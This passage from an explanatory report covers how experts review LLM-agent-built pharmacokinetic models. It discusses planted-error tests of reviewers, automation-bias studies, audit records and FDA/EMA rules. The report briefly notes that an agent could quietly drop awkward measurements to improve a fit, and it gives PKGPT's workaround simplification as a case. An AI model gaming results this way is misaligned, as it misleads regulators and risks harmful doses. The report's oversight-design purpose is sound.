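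The main argument for a **checklist** is the warfarin model, which looked normal by every other trigger. A well-written item requires the reviewer to enter a number instead of a tick. For example, asking "What dose does the model give at a creatinine clearance of 20 and of 120 mL/min?" would expose the expert's weak kidney effect, but asking "Is kidney function included?" would not. None of the experiments described above tested a written checklist, so its benefit to a human reviewer is an inference.

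If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and miss errors independently, together they catch 91%. The second reviewer should work without seeing the first's verdict, since a colleague's approval can also influence their judgment. Pairing people with different training helps too, because a clinician may notice a dose that no hospital would give, while a modeller may notice that the dose was based on data from only three patients.

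Some experimental evidence supports a second opinion from software. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case that combined the ratings of three other LLMs. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

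### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

A company can find out how good its reviewers are by planting errors. Someone outside the review team simulates data from a known model, fits a model with one deliberate error, and mixes it in with the ordinary work. The errors should resemble those that agents and people have really made:

- a peripheral volume ten times too large
- no absorption delay
- no effect of weight on clearance
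- a kidney effect with a power of 0.24 when the true power is 1

After planting the error, the tester has to refit the rest of the model. Otherwise, the plots won't match the estimates, and the reviewer can spot the inconsistency without knowing anything about the drug. The tester should count the error as caught only if the reviewer identifies it, because a reviewer who rejects the model for an unrelated reason would have missed it.

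The test also needs to include sound models, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A reviewer with the same habit would send good models back and have less time to check the bad ones.

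Suppose a reviewer catches all 20 planted errors. A reviewer whose true detection rate is p will do this with probability p²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.86

The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore about 86%, so after a perfect score, the reviewer could still be missing one error in seven. The bound depends heavily on the size of the test:

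| Errors caught | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

If the 20 errors consist of five each of four kinds, a perfect score supports a lower bound of only 55% on the detection rate for each kind. The overall lower bound of 86% applies only to the mix of errors in the test. A reviewer who is excellent at spotting impossible volumes but poor at spotting weak kidney effects can get a high score if most of the planted errors are impossible volumes.

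Reviewers may also look harder when they expect errors. If half of the test models are faulty but only one real model in fifty is, the test will probably overstate how well the reviewer does in routine work. Spreading the test models over a year makes them harder to recognise and spreads out the work. At half a day per review, 20 faulty and 20 sound models take 20 working days. A small team might pool several reviewers' results, but it would then learn how the team performs and not which member needs help.

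### When software and reviewer miss the same errors

A reviewer's detection rate can mislead even if the company has measured it well, because the reviewer sees only the models that the software has let through. Suppose a hypothetical batch contains 100 faulty models. In 60 of them, the fault shows up in the statistics, for instance as a failed covariance step. In the other 40, the output looks normal, but the model leaves out a patient factor or understates its effect. The software catches 95% of the first group and 10% of the second.

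Reviewer A is a specialist in diagnostics and catches 95% of the visible faults and 25% of the hidden ones. Reviewer B knows the drug well but reads diagnostics less carefully. This reviewer catches 50% of the visible faults and 92.5% of the hidden ones. Each would catch 67 of the 100 faults in the full batch.

| | Fault shows in the statistics | Output looks normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 60 | 40 | 100 |
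| Still there after the software's checks | 3 | 36 | 39 |
| Still there after reviewer A | 0.15 | 27 | about 27 |
| Still there after reviewer B | 1.5 | 2.7 | about 4 |

A company that multiplied the overall rates would expect 13 of the 39 remaining models (a third) to get past whichever reviewer it used. With reviewer A, 26 do, because the errors A is good at catching are ones the software has already caught. The company could have discovered this by planting errors only in models that had passed the software's checks.

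People and AI make some of the same mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, 38.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it even though the doctors couldn't see it. When they could see it, 55.8% matched, but the difference was not statistically significant.

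Much of the doctors' agreement with the assistant's errors may therefore have come from the cases, which the team had chosen to be difficult, and hiding the assistant's output wouldn't have prevented it. With drug models, an LLM and a pharmacologist might similarly share an error because both learned a textbook assumption from the same papers. The team's affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, though the doctors' matching errors don't make its product look good.

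### Workload and loss of skill

At 30 minutes a run, one computer can produce 16 models in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who needs half a day for each can examine two. If managers respond by asking for faster reviews, quality may fall more than they expect. In the pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues gave participants ten seconds for half of the images. Participants abandoned correct answers just as often with the time limit as without it, but their average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. The team also found that people gave the AI's estimate more weight when time was short.

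Limiting the number of models sent to a reviewer is safer than limiting the time spent on each. Software can discard failed fits and send one candidate per dataset, along with close alternatives and the reasons for any flags. For PKGPT, this would have reduced the number of models to review from nine to three. The time for each review should depend on the risk of the intended use.

Over time, reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. The expert in Kwack and colleagues' study added body weight and an absorption delay to the warfarin model because pharmacometricians learn to expect them, partly by building models that fail without them. If agents build all the models, junior staff will get less of that practice.

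The direct evidence for such a loss is weak. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may stop generating their own diagnoses, but it relies largely on opinion pieces and surveys. The indirect evidence is stronger. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, and experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. They had learned mostly by doing the task themselves. It is unknown whether years of supervising software would give the same protection.

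Automation could also improve some skills. People who build models by hand spend much of their time fixing code, which teaches them little about drugs. A reviewer who checks forty models a year will also see more kinds of data than someone who builds five.

Regular practice at building models by hand is a sensible precaution because it also gives the team an independent check on the agent. If a team with 40 models a year rebuilds four of them, at about a week each, the work takes about four weeks. Junior staff should do some of it before they see the agent's model, then discuss the differences with a senior colleague.

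A planted-error test with 20 errors is too small to reliably detect a slow decline in a reviewer's skill from one year to the next. Suppose a reviewer catches all 20 errors one year and 17 of 20 the next. If the reviewer's skill hadn't changed, three misses among those 40 errors would all fall in the second year about 12% of the time. A team would have to combine results from several reviewers or several years to tell a slow decline from chance.

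## Recording the review and signing off for a regulator

By the time a regulator's assessors examine a drug model, the agent's session is over and the reviewer may have forgotten why they accepted the result. The assessors have to rely on the company's files, which should let them trace the work from the original data to the recommended dose and find any step they disagree with.

Two documents cover most of what assessors expect to see: the 2022 guidance on population pharmacokinetics, which FDA lists as final, and the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Reporting the Results of Population Pharmacokinetic Analyses* (2007). The European guideline took effect in 2008, and its first version is still current, according to the agency's web page *Reporting the results of population pharmacokinetic analyses*. Both documents predate LLM agents that can build models, so a company has to work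 out for itself how they apply to an agent.

### What to keep

The rows on the AI system and its instructions are suggestions. The others mostly follow the two documents.

| Part of the record | What to save |
|---|---|
| Data | The original files, the file the agent used, the code that converted one into the other, and every exclusion with its reason |
| AI system | The exact version of the LLM, the version of the agent's own code and the date of each run |
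| Instructions | All prompts and replies, and settings such as the temperature |
| Candidate models | Each model the agent fitted, its OFV, whether it converged, and why the agent or a person rejected it |
| Final model | The code, starting values, full output and version of the fitting software |
| Diagnostics | The plots and test results, including the unfavourable ones |
| Expert's decision | What the expert checked, accepted or overruled, and why |

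Data exclusions need particular care when an AI agent builds the model, because removing awkward measurements is an easy way to improve the fit. FDA asks companies to justify any data they leave out and, where possible, to set the exclusion rules in advance. If a modeller drops suspected outliers during model development, the company should refit the final model with them included and see how much the estimates change. FDA generally discourages removing all of a patient's data unless the cause was a protocol violation or another human error.

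Locking the data file doesn't fully prevent this, since NONMEM code can contain an instruction to ignore certain rows. As a safeguard, EMA suggests listing the number of patients and measurements used in each run. If the number of measurements falls from 400 to 391 between two runs, their OFVs are no longer comparable, and someone has to find out why nine are missing.

The review record needs the AI system's version as well as its product name. Kwack and colleagues say they used Gemini 3.0 Flash, which they chose partly from a public ranking they consulted on 15 February 2025. Google didn't release its first Gemini 3 model until late that year, so the date is probably a misprint for 2026. The error doesn't affect their results, but an inspector who found a similar one in a submission would have to ask which model had done the work. The inspector wouldn't need to ask if the software saved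 the version automatically.

The rejected candidates matter because the final model can give a false impression of how the agent arrived at it. For warfarin, PKGPT started with random effects on three parameters, and that fit failed. It then simplified the model several times before settling on its best model, which has one volume for everyone and no random variation around it. The missing variation therefore looks more like a workaround than a finding, but an assessor who saw only the final model might conclude that patients' volumes hardly differ.

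PKGPT makes this history easy to recover because it saves the code and output of every NONMEM run. But those files don't include the LLM's prompts or replies, and a single PKGPT run involves 20 to 50 LLM calls. A company should save these exchanges too. The reasons an LLM gives may not be what drove its choice, but the exchanges at least show what information it had.

FDA also wants to be able to reproduce all of a company's conclusions from the submitted code and data. That is straightforward for the final estimates, but repeating the agent's search exactly may be impossible, especially if the vendor has withdrawn that version of the LLM. With a complete log, an assessor can still refit any candidate model and judge whether rejecting it was reasonable.

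The FDA asks for the files of the base model, the final model and the key intermediate ones. PKGPT's best runs each involved only six to nine NONMEM fits, so a company could describe every one. Describing every fit would be pointless for a pyDarwin search over a million possible models. An assessor would learn more from the list of permitted features, the scoring rule and the best few candidates.

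### Two review entries

Suppose an agent has modelled an invented antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. Its clearance is 3 L/h at a creatinine clearance of 60 mL/min, and the target average concentration is 2.5 mg/L. One reviewer writes:

> I reviewed run 7. The diagnostics are acceptable and the estimates are plausible. Approved.

Another reviewer writes:

> Run 7 is meant for choosing starting doses in adults with a creatinine clearance of 15 to 60 mL/min. Before opening the output, I wrote down that I expected a total volume of 15 to 20 L and a clearance roughly proportional to creatinine clearance. Run 7 has a peripheral volume of 140 L and no kidney effect. When I fixed that volume at 12 L and refitted, the objective function value (OFV) rose by only 1.8, so the data hardly support 140 L. Adding creatinine clearance then lowered the OFV by 22, with an exponent of 0.8 (95%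 interval 0.5 to 1.1). I reject run 7 and propose run 7b, which has both changes. At a creatinine clearance of 20 mL/min, this lowers the daily dose from 180 to 75 mg. Only four of the 60 patients were below 30 mL/min, so a clinician should decide whether to require blood-level monitoring.

An assessor can repeat both refits and recalculate the dose, and can also disagree, for instance by arguing that four patients are too few to support any dose at 20 mL/min. The first entry contains nothing an assessor can check, and the reviewer could have written it without opening the output.

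The second entry took perhaps ten minutes longer to write, not counting the refits, which the reviewer needed anyway. The company should save the written expectation with a time stamp, because a reviewer could otherwise fill it in after seeing the results.

### Plausibility and covariates in the two documents

FDA recommends comparing estimates with those from earlier analyses and checking whether they are physiologically plausible. It also states that a model "should be biologically plausible, consistent with current knowledge", and that the data and equations should be sufficient to identify its parameters. The company's report should discuss whether the covariate relationships are physiologically plausible and large enough to matter clinically. Under this guidance, a company would have to address PKGPT's peripheral volume of 149 L and the human expert's weak kidney effect.

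FDA wants the executive summary to report results as effects on patients' drug exposure rather than as model parameters. That would help with tobramycin, because a reader might overlook a missing covariate in a table of estimates but would probably notice a chart showing the same exposure for patients with healthy and failing kidneys.

EMA puts less emphasis on plausible estimates, mentioning them only as one of several examples of what a company may evaluate. It is stricter about planning and says that, before the analysis, the company should list the covariates it will test and give a biological, pharmacological or clinical rationale for each. An agent that tries every column in the data file doesn't meet this expectation unless someone has first written down why each column might matter.

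Both agencies limit what a company can conclude about a covariate left out of the model. According to FDA, nobody can claim that a covariate does or doesn't affect exposure if the study included too few patients with it or too narrow a range of values. For a label to state that a factor has no effect, EMA expects convincing support, such as a confidence interval for the effect. Creatinine clearance failed PKGPT's 3.84-point test for tobramycin, but a company couldn't conclude from that result that kidney function doesn't matter. It would have to show that the confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to change the dose.

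EMA asks a company that picks a simpler structural model over one with a lower OFV to present and justify its reasons. It does not ask this of a company that picks the model with the lowest OFV. This may have worked well enough with human modellers, who had usually thought about the drug while developing the model. An agent can arrive at the model with the lowest OFV without considering the drug, as PKGPT's tobramycin model showed, so companies should record their reasons for accepting an agent's model as well as for overruling it.

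Kwack and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by L.-F. Hsu of common issues in population pharmacokinetic reports submitted to the FDA. It covers applications for new drugs and biologics from 2012 to 2021. LLM agents weren't available then, so the survey can't show which new kinds of mistake these agents introduce.

### Responsibility and oversight in the documents on AI

The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (September 2024) states as its key principle that the company running the trial or applying for approval must ensure that all its algorithms, models and datasets are fit for purpose. The company therefore can't blame the LLM's vendor for a bad model.

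EMA may ask for the full model architecture, training data and development logs if a company uses AI in a clinical trial in a way that could seriously affect patients or the regulator's decision, and the agency hasn't already qualified the method for that use. When the AI comes from a third party, EMA expects its maker to have supplied these details through a qualification procedure. A company that rents a general-purpose LLM can hardly meet that expectation, because the vendor probably hasn't put the model through such a procedure for drug modelling.

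It is unclear how strictly EMA would apply this to an agent that only writes NONMEM code. The paper covers any model developed through machine learning, including LLMs, but much of its technical advice suits models whose predictions are the evidence. The FDA's 2025 draft is similarly unclear. EMA recommends contacting the agency whenever the effect on its decision could be high, which would normally include dosing models. For high-risk uses, it also expects a new evaluation after any significant change to the underlying software, so a company would probably have to retest its agent when the vendor updates the LLM.

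EMA's clearest demand for human supervision is that companies closely supervise any AI they use to draft, translate or review product information, because language models can produce text that is plausible but wrong. Product information includes the dosing instructions, so EMA wants people to check the sentence that gives the dose, but it makes no equally specific request for the model that produced the number. The paper lists "human agency and oversight" among its ethical principles without attaching any particular checks.

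The two agencies then agreed on ten short principles, published as EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Three of them bear directly on expert review:

- Oversight should be proportionate to the risk of the model in its context of use.
- Companies should document data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions so that others can trace and verify them.
- Performance assessments should cover the complete system, including how people and the AI interact.

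Under the last of these, a company that relies on expert review should test the experts as well as the agent, for example by planting errors. But the principles don't specify who must approve a model or what that person must check. The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that the principles aren't formal guidance for industry, though it expects formal guidance to follow.

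### Does the EU AI Act apply?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will apply only to high-risk AI systems. It will require their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it specifically mentions the danger of automation bias. High-risk systems are mainly AI used in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. Building a population pharmacokinetic model for a submission isn't one of the listed purposes.

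Lawyers who advise drug companies take much the same view of the industry as a whole. *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI* (Sommer and Chatzidimitriadou, 2024) says that the Act regulates only a small subset of the AI systems used in the life sciences. *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) says that most uses of AI in the life of a medicine won't face the high-risk requirements.

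The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a company built in-house just to develop drug models might qualify. But the general-purpose LLM underneath it was not developed solely for research, and a lawyer could question whether preparing a commercial application counts as scientific research. For most such agents, the exemption makes little difference to whether Article 14 applies, because they wouldn't be high-risk even without it.

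EMA notes that AI software may count as a medical device if a hospital uses it to recommend a dose for an individual patient, and the high-risk rules may then apply. A company that turns its agent-built model into a bedside dosing tool should therefore check the software's legal status again.

### Law, recommendations and good practice

The word "should" appears throughout these documents. In its guidance, FDA uses it to mean recommended but not required. The table separates the legal duties from the rest.

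| Status | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| Required by law | In the US, a company official or representative signs the application. In the EU, qualified experts draw up and sign its detailed summaries. Companies must also comply with data protection law. |
| Recommended by regulators | The FDA's 2022 guidance, ICH M15, and EMA's reporting guideline and reflection paper |
| Good practice | The EMA–FDA principles, professional reporting guidelines, saved prompts and replies, and written expectations |

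Article 12 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for people, requires experts to sign the summaries in an application. This is probably the closest thing to a legal requirement for expert sign-off on a model, but it doesn't list the checks an expert must make on one.

Recommendations still matter in practice. A company may use another method, but it then has to convince the assessors that its method is good enough. Good practice can also gain official support. In *Reporting guidelines for population pharmacokinetic analyses*, Dykstra, Mehrotra and colleagues (2015) invited about 3,200 members of professional groups to answer a 91-question survey on how they report such models, and used the results to help draw up common guidelines. FDA's guidance refers companies to their work.

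None of these rules explicitly requires a person to check physiological plausibility. FDA's 2022 guidance and M15 both recommend plausible models but don't specify who should check them. This omission doesn't show that either agency would accept an automatic check. In 2022, FDA could reasonably assume that a person had built the model and would evaluate it.

The duty follows from the company's responsibility for what it submits. A program can do part of the work, such as comparing an estimate with a published range, and no rule forbids this. But if an impossible volume leads to a harmful dose, the company can't defend itself by saying that the model passed a software check. Kwack and colleagues go further and assign the final judgement on clinical plausibility to human experts alone. Good evidence supports this scientific recommendation, but it has no legal force.

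### Sending trial data to an outside provider

PKGPT runs NONMEM on the user's computer but sends information to Google's LLM at each step. According to Kwack and colleagues, this information includes the model's code, OFV, estimates and shrinkage, as well as the number of values, mean and standard deviation for each variable. PKGPT doesn't upload individual patients' records.

Summary statistics can still reveal something about a patient if the group is small and the agent sends them more than once. Suppose 12 patients have a mean weight of 70 kg. The modeller excludes one of them, and the mean for the remaining 11 is 66 kg. The excluded patient's weight must be

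12 × 70 − 11 × 66 = 114 kg

The same subtraction would give the patient's age and creatinine clearance. An outsider would need other information to identify the patient from these values, so the risk is modest, but it is larger for a rare disease or a single-hospital trial. The agent also reveals commercial secrets, because the estimates describe how an unapproved drug behaves in people.

A company that processes personal data in the EU must comply with EU data protection law, whatever software it uses. EMA recommends a risk assessment for the specific AI system. The company should consider whether anonymous data would be enough and, if not, send only what the task needs. A modelling agent might need only rounded averages, and it does not need a new mean each time someone excludes a patient. Removing the drug's name protects commercial secrets but weakens the LLM's plausibility checks.

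EMA also warns that LLMs are particularly prone to memorising their training data. This becomes a problem if the vendor trains future models on customers' prompts, so the contract should forbid that training. It should also specify how long the vendor stores prompts and in which countries.

Kwack and colleagues suggest running an open-source LLM on the company's own computers so that nothing is sent outside the company. The agent may be worse, since the small local LLM that Ferrara and colleagues tested did far worse than the best rented one. Larger open LLMs may narrow that gap, but a company should measure it on simulated data before switching, because an agent that builds worse drug models leaves more errors for the reviewers to catch.

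The company should store the audit trail under the same access rules as the trial data, because a complete log of prompts and replies contains every summary the agent sent.
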